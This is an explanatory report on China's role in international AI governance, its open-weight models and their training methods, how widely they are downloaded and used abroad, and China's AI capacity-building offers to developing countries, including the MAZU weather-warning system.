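# China's Contributions to Global AI and Its Role in International AI Security Governance

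## Who speaks for China on AI, and where

China and the United States lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), and since October 2023 the Chinese government has also campaigned to shape the international rules for it. Its officials say that Chinese companies generously supply AI models that anyone can download, and that the Chinese state provides applications and training to poorer countries. They also say that every country should have an equal voice in governing AI, with the United Nations (UN) at the centre and humans always in control. American politicians and several American AI companies accuse Chinese developers of illicitly extracting technology from American models, a charge that Beijing calls "groundless" (Ng and Chan, 2026, *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world*, Associated Press).

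Much of the record comes from Chinese ministries and Xinhua, the state news agency. These sources are good evidence of what the government claims, but not of whether its claims are true.

### Open weights, open source and paid access

A chatbot runs on a large language model, which consists mostly of parameters, also called weights. These are billions or trillions of numbers that a computer adjusts during training until the model predicts text well. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

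Most leading American AI companies keep their models' weights on their own servers and sell access. Customers send requests through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. The companies can log requests, raise prices, turn customers away or withdraw a model.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model's parameters. Anyone can then copy them, run the model on their own machines, train it further on their own data and, if the licence allows, share the result. The developer cannot recall the copies or stop users from training away the safeguards. Open source, in programmers' strict sense, also requires publishing whatever an outsider would need to study and rebuild the system, including the training code and at least a full account of the training data. Few well-known models from any country meet that standard, but Chinese officials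 and most journalists say "open source" when they mean open weights. Ng and Chan use the term this way for Kimi K3, which the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released in July 2026, and GLM-5.2, which its competitor Z.ai released a month earlier.

Many people who are free to download a model also lack the hardware to run it. Moonshot says Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which even at one byte each would need about 2.8 terabytes of memory, far more than any personal computer has. Most users of a model this size will therefore still pay a company to host it, though they can choose a host other than the developer, including one in another country. People with modest equipment can use smaller models, including derivative models made by compressing or further training a published one.

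### The developers and the state

Four companies come up repeatedly. DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, co-founded. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud-computing group, makes the Qwen models and is listed in New York and Hong Kong. Moonshot AI, a start-up founded in 2023, has Alibaba as an investor. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, was founded by Tsinghua University researchers in 2019 and has taken money from city government funds.

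None of the four is a state enterprise, but the Chinese state still has power over private companies. Regulators fined Alibaba a record 18.2 billion yuan in 2021 during a wider crackdown on technology firms. A developer that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must first pass a security assessment and register the model, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an account of the Chinese and American agencies involved in AI. The armed forces also run small teams in several cities that look for useful commercial technology and connect it with military users.

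Whether the government also directs what these firms release is harder to establish. Kimi K3 came out just as the World AI Conference (WAIC) opened in Shanghai, and the editors of DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of comments by outside specialists, called the timing "seemingly coordinated". That is possible, but Ng and Chan put the number of companies at the conference at more than 1,100, and a start-up would have reason to launch a product at the country's best-attended AI fair without official prompting.

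### The bodies behind the policy

No single Chinese agency is in charge of AI policy. Communist Party commissions set the direction, and ministries and other agencies below them write nearly all the rules. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, the analyst Matt Sheehan explains what each body does. He warns that outsiders can see little of the rivalries between them and that parts of his account are informed speculation.

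The Cyberspace Administration of China is the regulator. It has written and enforces binding rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI and the labelling of AI-made content. Until about two years ago, its main concern was political, namely keeping AI from upsetting the state's controls on online content. Its concerns have since widened to cyberattacks, psychological harm and loss of human control. It serves as the office of a party commission chaired by Cai Qi, Xi Jinping's chief of staff, and its director is also a deputy head of the party's Propaganda Department.

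The Cyberspace Administration came late to this role. It was marginal in the years after the 2017 national AI plan, when the Ministry of Science and Technology led and officials treated AI as one more technology to develop (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The science ministry has since moved closer to the party and now houses the office of the Central Science and Technology Commission. It advises the leadership on where AI is heading and funds major projects, but has a smaller role in regulation. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles industrial uses and technical standards. It co-signs the Cyberspace Administration's rules, and institutes under it do much of the testing.

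According to Sheehan, ChatGPT's debut alarmed Chinese leaders, who saw how far behind the United States they were and told the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, to coordinate AI policy across the ministries. They never announced this, and Sheehan could not establish how the coordination works or how well it works. Publicly, the commission leads AI Plus, the programme for spreading AI through the economy.

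Two ministries deal mainly with foreigners. The Ministry of Commerce handles export controls and other trade measures, though the planning commission can step in when a case involves strategic technology. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs leads diplomacy on AI, and the head of its arms control department has the title of coordinator for AI affairs. In the Asia Society's view, the foreign ministry lacks the technical staff, rank and budget to direct the agencies that run AI at home, and relies on outside experts such as those at Tsinghua University. A foreign government may therefore hear China's position from diplomats who cannot make commitments for the regulator, the planners or the army.

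China has no close equivalent of the government institutes that test advanced models in Britain and the United States. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which appeared in February 2025, is a network of existing laboratories and think tanks. It does not evaluate models itself, though several members do.

### The forums

- The UN General Assembly, where every member state has one vote and resolutions on AI do not bind, set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which, according to the think tank Brookings, met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026.
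- The UN Security Council, which can bind states, has debated AI since 2023; China is one of five permanent members with a veto.
- The talks in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons deal with lethal autonomous weapons and proceed by consensus, so one state can block a result.
- The AI summits, a series that Britain began in 2023 and that moved on to Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, produce voluntary declarations.
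- BRICS, a club of large emerging economies, takes its name from Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa and has since enlarged.
- The Shanghai Cooperation Organization brings China together with Russia, India, Pakistan, Iran and Central Asian states, mainly on security.
- Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) groups 21 economies around the Pacific, the United States among them; China held the chair in 2026.
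- WAIC, the yearly conference in Shanghai, combines a trade fair with a high-level meeting on governance, and as host China sets the agenda.

APEC matters here in large part because of who attends. In *AI Safety in China #23*, the Beijing-based consultancy Concordia AI counted three consecutive years in which the Chinese and American presidents had met on the sidelines of the summit. They met for a fourth consecutive year in Shenzhen in November 2026.

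### Timeline

- October 2023: Xi proposes the Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles.
- November 2023: a vice-minister of science, Wu Zhaohui, represents China at the first AI summit, in Britain.
- May 2024: Chinese and American officials hold their first intergovernmental dialogue on AI, in Geneva.
- July 2024: the UN General Assembly adopts, by consensus, a Chinese-sponsored resolution on AI capacity-building, meaning help for countries to develop and use AI themselves.
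- September 2024: China's cybersecurity standards committee issues its AI Safety Governance Framework, a catalogue of risks and responses.
- November 2024: Xi and President Biden affirm in Lima that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons.
- February 2025: Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing attends the Paris summit.
- 26 July 2025: Premier Li Qiang proposes a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at WAIC, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).
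- 15 September 2025: version 2.0 of the safety framework adds a system for grading risks and addresses loss of control.
- 1 November 2025: Xi puts the WAICO proposal to APEC leaders in Gyeongju, South Korea.
- 19 May 2026: days after President Trump's visit to Beijing, the Foreign Ministry confirms plans for a government dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).
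- 16 July 2026: 29 countries sign the WAICO agreement, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).
- 17 July 2026: Xi opens WAIC with a speech on AI governance.
- September 2026: Trump and Xi agree to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House expects to meet by November, as reported by Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.
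- November 2026: China becomes the first of 38 founding members to approve the WAICO agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).
- 19 November 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen and discuss AI.

The two governments described the Shenzhen meeting differently. The state-run Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer communication on the risks of AI and for lasting human control, but does not mention an agreement. Trump told reporters the next day that the two had agreed on "joint guardrails", without saying what they would be, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that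 use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

### Xi's four points

The fullest recent statement of China's position is Xi's address at WAIC on 17 July, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026). Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, one of the DigiChina contributors, notes that Xi had previously made most of his remarks on AI in closed Politburo study sessions, and outsiders saw only summaries. The government published this address in full.

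Xi began by urging countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing" and to spread AI through both old and new industries. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China found this notable because observers had begun to doubt that Chinese firms could keep giving models away, since training costs keep rising and more capable models may be more dangerous to release. She took the speech to mean that Beijing is not ready to abandon open source yet. However, Xi did not promise that any particular company would keep publishing its weights.

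His second point was risk and control. He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control", and near the end he spoke of the need to "forestall loss of control". Arcesati knows of no earlier time he used that phrase about AI specifically. She doubts that it shows a worry about machines with aims of their own, since in Chinese policy "control" can also mean political control or a preference for domestic technology. The Foreign Ministry's summary, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), includes the line about human control but omits the one about losing it, perhaps only for brevity.

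Under the same heading, Xi told countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. China has long made this complaint, mainly about American restrictions that keep advanced chips out of the country. The two halves of the point are easier to connect in Chinese than in English because the word *anquan* covers both safety and security.

Xi's third point, on culture, was that AI should not erode the diversity of civilizations and that its values should rest on "humanity's common values". Johanna Costigan, DigiChina's editor-at-large, expects the line to appeal to governments without a leading AI laboratory, which is most governments. But Taiwan is building a language model on its own government data, minority languages and traditional characters, partly to depend less on Chinese models, and Costigan finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting that.

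Xi turned last to global governance. He called for "true multilateralism", a consensus-based framework "at an early date", common technical standards, and help for the Global South, the group of developing countries in which China includes itself. To support this, he pledged training places, cooperation centres and a weather-warning system. He mentioned the UN in a single clause, saying countries should "recognize the important role" it plays. He gave far more room to WAICO, the new organization headquartered in Shanghai, and called it a milestone in the history of AI.

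## What Chinese developers release and who uses it

When Xi called for open source in July 2026, Chinese companies had been publishing open-weight models for about three years. The table lists the main releases from the four developers introduced above and leaves out many smaller ones.

| Family | Up to the end of 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3 (December 2024), R1 (January 2025) | Final versions of V4-Flash (31 July) and V4-Pro (13 August) |
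| Qwen (Alibaba) | Qwen2.5 (September 2024), Qwen3 (April 2025) | Qwen3.5 (February), Qwen3.8-Max (August) |
| Kimi (Moonshot AI) | K2 (July 2025) | K2.5 (January), K2.6 (April), K3 (July), K3.1 Pro (November) |
| GLM (Z.ai) | GLM-4.5 (July 2025) | GLM-5 (February), GLM-5.2 (June) |

Alibaba had released more than 470 Qwen models by November 2026, according to *China's Open-Source AI Ecosystem Fuels Global Innovation* (Wang, 2026), an article from the state-run China Economic Net. Some are small enough to run on a phone. The largest, Qwen3.8-Max, has 2.4 trillion parameters, according to *焦点访谈｜开源共享赋能创新 中国AI智惠世界* (2026), a programme from the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV.

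DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai publish fewer models, and their best-known ones are very large. In almost every month of 2026, the largest open-weight model from a Chinese laboratory was bigger than anything an American laboratory released, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026). The article summarises an August report by Hugging Face, an American company that runs the main public store of open models.

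Other Chinese companies published more models on Hugging Face after DeepSeek's R1 became famous in January 2025. Baidu published nothing there in 2024 and more than 100 models in 2025, according to the site's spring review (Hugging Face, 2026). ByteDance and Tencent increased their releases eight- or ninefold.

### Methods that others took up

Chinese laboratories have often published their training methods as well as their model weights. According to Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026), most of the papers popular with the site's users come from Chinese organisations, and DeepSeek has more followers there than any other organisation.

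DeepSeek's first influential design made very large models cheap to run. The company described it in its report on DeepSeek-V2 in May 2024 and scaled it up in V3 that December. Part of the saving comes from a mixture of experts. A language model passes each token, a word or piece of a word, through a stack of layers. An ordinary model uses all its parameters for every token. Most layers of V3 contain 256 separate blocks, called experts, plus one that every token uses. A small component called the router scores the experts for each token and picks the top eight. As a result, V3 uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token.

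The rest of the saving comes from compressed attention, which DeepSeek calls multi-head latent attention. In attention, a model calculates how much each earlier token matters to the current one. For every earlier token it needs keys, which it matches against the current token, and values, which it reads from the tokens that match. The model keeps both in memory to avoid recalculating them. In long conversations, or with many users at once, this memory can run out before the chip's computing speed becomes the limit.

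An ordinary attention layer with DeepSeek-V3's dimensions would store 32,768 numbers per token. V3's layer stores 576, about one fifty-seventh as many. Of these, 512 are a summary and 64 help the layer keep track of word order, and it computes the keys and values from them.

People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) credits DeepSeek with innovations in the mixture-of-experts design that researchers worldwide then explored. That credit is fair, though DeepSeek did not invent the design. Google researchers had trained very large mixtures of experts several years earlier, and the French company Mistral released an open-weight one, Mixtral, in December 2023. DeepSeek's contribution was to use many small experts and combine them with compressed attention. Mistral adopted that combination for Mistral Large 3 in December 2025.

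DeepSeek also published a cheaper form of reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The usual method at the time trained a second network, often as large as the model itself, to predict how well the model would do. Without that prediction, the method could not tell whether a score was better or worse than expected. DeepSeek's method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), appeared in February 2024 in a paper on mathematical reasoning and does without the second network. The model answers the same question several times, and GRPO compares each score with the rest of the group:

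advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose the model tries a problem four times and is right once, scoring one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong one. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct answer has an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong answer has −0.58. Training makes the correct answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely, with a limit that keeps each step small. If all four answers are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Developers therefore need problems that the model solves only some of the time.

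Mistral used a modified version of GRPO for Magistral, its first reasoning model, in June 2025. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, used its own variant for OLMo 3 later that year.

DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, applied GRPO to models that reason at length before they answer. OpenAI had shown with o1, in September 2024, that such models could do much better at mathematics and coding, but it did not publish the training method. DeepSeek began with an experiment, R1-Zero. It gave the V3 base model problems whose answers a program could check and applied GRPO, without any worked solutions to imitate. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students, the model's score rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. Its answers grew longer, and it began to recheck its own steps. But the answers were hard to read and sometimes switched between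 languages, so DeepSeek used a longer recipe for R1 itself:

1. Train the base model on a few thousand readable worked solutions.
2. Apply GRPO to problems with checkable answers.
3. Have the resulting model solve many more problems, keep the good solutions, and retrain the base model on about 600,000 of them plus 200,000 examples of other tasks.
4. Run a final round of reinforcement learning that also rewards helpful and harmless answers.

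DeepSeek then trained six smaller models on about 800,000 of these examples. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. Four of the six started from Qwen models and two from Llama, the open-weight family of the American company Meta. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a study of open-model use by two researchers at the publication Interconnects AI, reports 24.8 million downloads of R1 by May 2026 and 24.7 million of the distilled version with 32 billion parameters, which needs far less hardware.

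Developers abroad quickly took up R1's training method. Within days of the release, Hugging Face staff started Open R1, a public project to reproduce it, and in 2025 Nvidia used R1's answers as training data for its Llama Nemotron models. The Allen Institute had already described part of the method, reinforcement learning on checkable answers, in November 2024, but R1 was the first open-weight model to come close to o1 with it.

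The most recent methods came with Kimi K3. Moonshot published its weights on 27 July 2026, along with a technical report and three pieces of training infrastructure, MoonEP, FlashKDA and AgentEnv (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). Moonshot claims in its launch post (Kimi, 2026) that K3 gains about 2.5 times as much from a given amount of computing as K2 did. It attributes this to changes in architecture, training and data together, without saying how much each contributed.

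K3 accepts up to a million tokens at once, and compressed attention still stores something for every earlier token. Kimi Delta Attention instead keeps a table of fixed size, so the work per token stays the same however long the text gets. For each new token, the layer looks up what the table holds under that token's key, compares it with the new value, and writes in a correction. A learned gate lets older entries fade. A fixed table cannot hold every detail, though, and K3 also has layers that use a version of DeepSeek's compressed attention.

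In most models, each layer adds its output to a running total, and later layers receive only that total. Attention Residuals let a layer in K3 weigh the outputs of earlier layers separately and draw more on the useful ones.

K3 also activates a smaller share of its experts than V3, 16 out of 896. With so many experts, a router tends to overload a few and leave others nearly untrained. DeepSeek had handled this by raising or lowering an expert's score by a fixed step, chosen by its engineers, whenever the expert's load was off balance. Moonshot's Quantile Balancing calculates the adjustment from the distribution of the router's scores, so engineers don't have to choose a step size. Per-Head Muon is Moonshot's version of the Muon optimizer, the rule that turns errors into changes to the parameters. It separately optimizes each of the many heads that work in parallel in an attention layer.

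Moonshot built some of this on American work. Nvidia described a mixture-of-experts design named LatentMoE in December 2025, before Moonshot announced its "Stable LatentMoE", and the American researcher Keller Jordan published the Muon optimizer in 2024.

It is too early to say how far K3's methods will spread abroad, because a laboratory that decided in August to train a large model with them would probably not have finished by the end of November. Moonshot has also written code for vLLM, a widely used program for running models that began at the University of California, Berkeley. This code helps outsiders run K3 rather than train new models with its methods.

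### How far behind the best closed models

Moonshot wrote in July that K3 "still trails" two American models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The size of the gap depends on the test. On GDPval-AA, a test of professional tasks such as reports and spreadsheets run by the independent benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, K3 scored 1,668, against 1,760 for Fable 5 and 1,748 for Sol. The scores work like chess ratings, so the 92-point gap means judges would prefer Fable 5's work to K3's about 63% of the time.

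On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, K3 answered 43.5% correctly, compared with 44.5% for Sol and 53.3% for Fable 5. On FrontierSWE, a test of difficult programming tasks, K3 scored 81.2, compared with 71.3 for Sol and 86.6 for Fable 5.

Moonshot compiled this comparison and ran many of K3's tests itself, mostly in its own coding program, so the smaller differences mean little, but the broad pattern is clearer. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker Anthropic model, on all eight coding tests in the comparison and lost to Fable 5 on most of them. That puts it roughly one release behind Anthropic's best public model at the time. Other Chinese models were further behind. On DeepSWE, another programming test, GLM-5.2 scored 46.2, K3 67.5 and Sol 73.0.

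The July figures do not cover newer models from either side, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in November. American companies also have unreleased models, so public tests may understate their lead.

Lambert and Brand report that the top Chinese open-weight model overtook the top American one on Arena in December 2024, and that the Chinese lead had widened by January 2026. Arena is a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one.

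### Downloads

Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it in private, so nobody knows how many users these models have. Researchers rely on partial measures, most commonly Hugging Face download counts.

The site counts a download whenever a person or a program requests a model's files. An automatic test that fetches the same small model every night adds about 30 downloads a month, while a company that fetches a model once and serves it to a million customers may add only one. The count excludes downloads from other sites, including Alibaba's ModelScope.

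Models with fewer than 1 billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads in the site's history, and models with more than 100 billion account for 1%, according to The AI Wire. By August 2026, no model published that year was among the 25 most downloaded. Download counts are therefore a much better guide to the use of Qwen than of Kimi K3 or DeepSeek-V4. Lambert and Brand found that six small Qwen3 models had about 33 million downloads in February 2026, as many as everything from Z.ai, MiniMax, Mistral, Moonshot, Nvidia and OpenAI combined.

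To reduce noise, Lambert and Brand tracked only about 1,500 leading language models and filtered out unusual spikes in the earlier data. By their count, Chinese models passed American ones in downloads in the summer of 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had reached 1.15 billion downloads, against 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones. These figures group models by the developer's country, not the user's. Hugging Face observes that people mostly use models from their own region, so some of the Chinese total may come from users in China.

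American models still do well at some sizes. Among models with 100 to 250 billion parameters, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had 37.8 million downloads by May 2026, about six times as many as the next most downloaded model.

The figure Chinese officials and media quote most is 41%. It comes from Hugging Face's spring review, which said Chinese models accounted for "the plurality or 41% of downloads" over the past year. The review does not say what total this is a share of, but it attributes about half of all downloads to individuals and scattered groups with no clear home country. If Chinese models had 41% of all downloads, only about 9% would be left for the United States, Europe and the rest of the world, which Lambert and Brand's figures make very unlikely.

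The 41% is almost certainly China's share of downloads of models whose country of origin is known. Elijah Mwangi, a Nairobi-based scholar writing for allAfrica, includes that qualification when he calls China the largest source among "geographically identifiable models". If those models make up half of all downloads on Hugging Face, China's share of the total is about 20%. This estimate is rough because Hugging Face's figure of one half covers four years and the 41% covers one.

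CCTV reported that Chinese open models had 41% of the "global total", but that figure leaves out models of unknown origin and covers only one website. Wang, also writing for a state outlet, more carefully describes the 41% as a share of downloads on that website.

China's share of model downloads depends heavily on which models are counted, as two academic figures from 2025 show. Digital Today, a South Korean news site, cites researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Hugging Face who put the share at 17.1% for the year to August 2025. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki, Lund et al., 2025) analysed Hugging Face's weekly download records from June 2020 to August 2025. According to The Decoder's *China wins the open model race*, the paper's figures give China 44.2% and the United States 27.9% of downloads of popular new models.

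| Chinese share | Of what | Counted by |
|---|---|---|
| 17.1% | Downloads in the year to August 2025 | Researchers at MIT and Hugging Face |
| 41% | Downloads in the year to March 2026, probably only of models with a known country | Hugging Face |
| 44.2% | Downloads of popular new models in 2025 | Longpre and colleagues |
| 56% | Downloads of about 1,500 leading language models, November 2023 to March 2026 | Calculated from Lambert and Brand |

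Totals from Chinese companies and ministries are harder to check. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reported in August that Qwen had gained more than 3 billion downloads in six months. Global Times describes the same 3 billion as Qwen's total to date. Three billion in six months would average 500 million a month, more than three times the 153.6 million that Lambert and Brand counted for February. A total of 3 billion to date is easier to believe, but it would still require either rapid growth since March, when Lambert and Brand put Qwen's total at 942 million, or a broader count than theirs.

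China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology claims more than 10 billion downloads for all Chinese open models. According to Wang, that total comes from several companies across several sites, so it may include image models, speech models and ModelScope downloads, which Lambert and Brand do not count.

### Derivative models

A derivative shows that somebody has worked with a model, even if they only converted its file format. People who upload a derivative to Hugging Face can name the model it came from, and the site counts these labels. The count misses unlabeled derivatives and modified models that companies keep private.

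Published counts of Qwen derivatives range from about 100,000 to more than 300,000. In March 2026, *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress, gave a count of over 100,000. That same month, Hugging Face counted more than 113,000, or over 200,000 including every model with a Qwen tag. Its August count was 151,448, as quoted by Constellation Research. Growth explains most of the rise from 113,000, since Hugging Face reported 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day, or roughly 27,000 to 32,000 over five months.

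CCPIT, China's official trade-promotion body, gives Alibaba's figure of more than 300,000 alongside the 151,448 "on Hugging Face alone", which suggests that the other 150,000 or so models are on other sites. But ModelScope, the largest model-hosting site in China, held only a little over 120,000 models of every kind in November, according to Wang. Either other sites hold tens of thousands more, or Alibaba uses a looser definition. It may count every model with a Qwen tag, as Hugging Face's higher figure did. Alibaba's number is therefore not comparable with Hugging Face's totals for Google (82,506) or Meta.

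Even the stricter count includes models that nobody retrained. The AI Wire reports 28,531 conversions of Qwen models into GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary computers. If all of these are in the 151,448, they make up almost a fifth. Lambert and Brand exclude such conversions and models with five downloads or fewer, and still find that Chinese models made up 70% of new derivatives in February 2026, up from 10% in November 2023. Qwen alone made up 69% in February 2026.

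Most open models with more than 100 billion parameters that American developers released in 2026 started from a Chinese model, according to The AI Wire.

### Traffic on OpenRouter

OpenRouter is an American service that lets programmers reach models from many companies through a single account. It counts the tokens each model reads and writes, which measures use better than downloads do. But it covers only its own users, so it misses the ChatGPT app, companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, and anyone running a model on their own machines. It probably also over-represents programmers who shop around for the best price, which favours cheap models.

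Lambert and Brand report that the Chinese share of tokens on OpenRouter rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026. However, OpenRouter gave them figures only for the ten busiest open models each month, so the 72.7% excludes all closed models. An earlier analysis by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz found a rise from 1.2% in late 2024 to about 30% by August 2025, according to Finejin's *Naver's sovereign AI plan questioned over use of China's open-source technology*. A South China Morning Post headline, *China's open-source models make up 30% of global AI usage* (2025), presented that figure as a share of worldwide use.

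The rankings also change quickly. MiMo-V2-Flash, a model that the phone maker Xiaomi released in December 2025, had 27.2% of the traffic in Lambert and Brand's data by January 2026. Meta's share fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by that August.

People's Daily Online reports that Chinese models handled 119.1 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the week of 9 to 15 November 2026 and had been in first place for 29 weeks. It also reports that China itself uses more than 500 trillion tokens a day. The OpenRouter traffic is about 17 trillion tokens a day, roughly 3% of China's own use, so OpenRouter carries only a small part of the use of Chinese models.

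### The South Korean study

In October 2026 Rockbridge Network Korea, a private think tank, published a study of AI models in South Korea by Choi Seong-jin, a business professor at Hanyang University. He counted 1,845 derivative models that Korean accounts had put on Hugging Face between January and August. Of these, 49.3% were based on Chinese models, 35.9% on American ones and 14.9% on Korean ones, according to The Korea Times' *Nearly half of new Korean AI services based on Chinese foundation models* (2026). The Chinese share had been 1.2% in 2023 and 22% in 2025.

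Qwen accounts for almost all of the Chinese share, with 864 models, which leaves about 46 for all other Chinese families combined. The other well-known Chinese models are mostly very large, and few Korean developers are likely to have the equipment to adapt them. Qwen comes in many sizes, supports 119 languages and has plenty of software for customising it.

Choi counted published models, not "services" as some headlines said, and many of those models may be experiments that no customer ever used. He found little visible Chinese AI by his other measures. The Tribune's *Chinese AI powers half of Koreas new models* reports that no Chinese chatbot was among the ten most used AI apps in Korea in July, and that about 1,900 public code repositories belonging to 36 large Korean companies contained no reference to a Chinese model. But neither measure would detect a company that downloads Qwen and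 runs it inside its own product. An official at one Korean start-up said the company mainly uses Qwen and DeepSeek for services with heavy traffic.

Low prices are a large part of the attraction, but the savings are smaller than list prices suggest. Output prices for Chinese models were about one thirty-fourth of those for comparable top-tier models, but running a full set of benchmark tests on the Chinese models cost about a quarter as much, most likely because they used more tokens to do the same work. Choi also surveyed 102 small and medium-sized companies, and 80.2% said they worried about data leaks.

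Qwen's popularity has complicated the South Korean government's plans. The government has put about 200 billion won (roughly $150 million) into a programme to develop models that do not draw on foreign ones. It disqualified one contestant, Naver Cloud, for using parts of Qwen that convert images and sound into a form a language model can process. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, defends Naver on the grounds that the rules on borrowing open components were unclear at first. Choi advises Korean developers who want to compete to copy what made Qwen popular: licences that allow commercial use, a range of sizes and good tools for customisation.

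## Applications and training offered to developing countries

South Korean developers can adapt a Chinese model because they have engineers, data centres and a government willing to spend heavily on AI. Many countries in the Global South have little of any of these, so a free model alone is of limited use to them. The Chinese government says it is also helping to provide what they lack, through what diplomats call capacity-building. This help has five parts, and China's offer is stronger in some than in others.

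| Part | Why a country needs it | What China offers |
|---|---|---|
| Skills | To choose, adapt and maintain AI systems | Short courses, with 5,000 places promised over five years |
| Computing power | To train and run models | Paid cloud services, and a general promise of wider access |
| Data | To make AI work in local languages and conditions | Proposals for moving data across borders |
| Models | To have something to build on | Open-weight models from Chinese companies |
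| Finished applications | To use AI without building it | Mainly MAZU, a weather-warning system |

The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* (2025) divides the subject into "4Cs": connectivity, compute, context (mostly data) and competency. Including connectivity is useful because a flood warning sent by phone cannot reach a village that has no signal.

China's plans are broad on paper. In September 2024, Foreign Minister Wang Yi presented the AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All at a UN meeting that China and Zambia had called, according to the AI Ethics and Governance Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Capacity-Building Action Plan For Good and For All* (2024). The plan followed the General Assembly resolution of that July. According to Lingua Sinica, a publication about Chinese media and politics, it has ten points in five areas: infrastructure, models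 and applications, training, data, and safety.

Computing power is the vaguest part of China's offer. In July 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission and other agencies issued another plan, calling for "more inclusive intelligent computing services". Global Times' *China issues action plan for AI cooperation, development* (2026) quotes an adviser to the industry ministry who takes this to mean services for developing countries, but the article gives no number of chips, hours of computing or sum of money. American export controls have left China short of advanced chips, so it can give away models more easily than computing power. Alibaba and Huawei run data centres in Southeast Asia and the Middle East, but customers pay for what they use.

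The July plan also proposes "trustworthy cross-border data spaces" in selected industries. These might help companies that trade with China, but they would do less for a country that has no recordings of its smaller languages or keeps its hospital records on paper.

### MAZU

MAZU, an AI-powered weather warning system, is the application Chinese officials mention most. It is named after a sea goddess who protects fishermen, and the letters also stand for Multi-hazard, Alert, Zero-gap and Universal, according to the Associated Press of Pakistan's *China to extend AI-powered meteorological early warning system to 30 countries*. The China Meteorological Administration launched it at WAIC in July 2025 as a contribution to Early Warnings for All, a UN campaign to protect everyone with weather warnings by the end of 2027.

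The system combines satellite data, radar, numerical forecasting and AI, according to Meteorological Technology International, a trade magazine. Numerical forecasting uses the equations of physics to calculate, from measurements of the atmosphere, how air, heat and moisture will move. A good global forecast of this kind needs a supercomputer, which most poor countries do not have. An AI forecasting model instead learns from decades of past weather how the atmosphere tends to change. Training it is expensive, but it can then produce a forecast in minutes on modest equipment. China has three such models, Fenglei, Fengqing and Fengshun, which together forecast from minutes to seasons ahead, according to the Fujian Provincial Government (2026).

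A foreign weather service can use the cloud version of MAZU over the internet or receive a version that Chinese and local experts adapt to its needs. The Shanghai weather service also developed a version for cities. With any of these versions, someone must still send the warning, and local officials must know whom to move and where. In China, officials must act on a high-level warning, but a recipient country has to create that requirement itself.

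Chen Zhenlin, who heads the Chinese weather service, says more than 40 national weather agencies use the cloud version of MAZU and seven countries have customised versions, China Daily reports. In July 2026 Xi promised to "enable 30 countries to use" MAZU within five years, which, taken literally, is fewer countries than Chen says already use it.

Xi most likely meant customised versions. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai-developed weather early-warning system expands overseas application* (2026) describes the pledge as support for "deployment" in 30 countries, and officials use the same word for the first seven. If he did, China has promised 23 or 30 more, depending on whether those seven count. That is five or six a year, slightly fewer than it reported in the first year after the launch.

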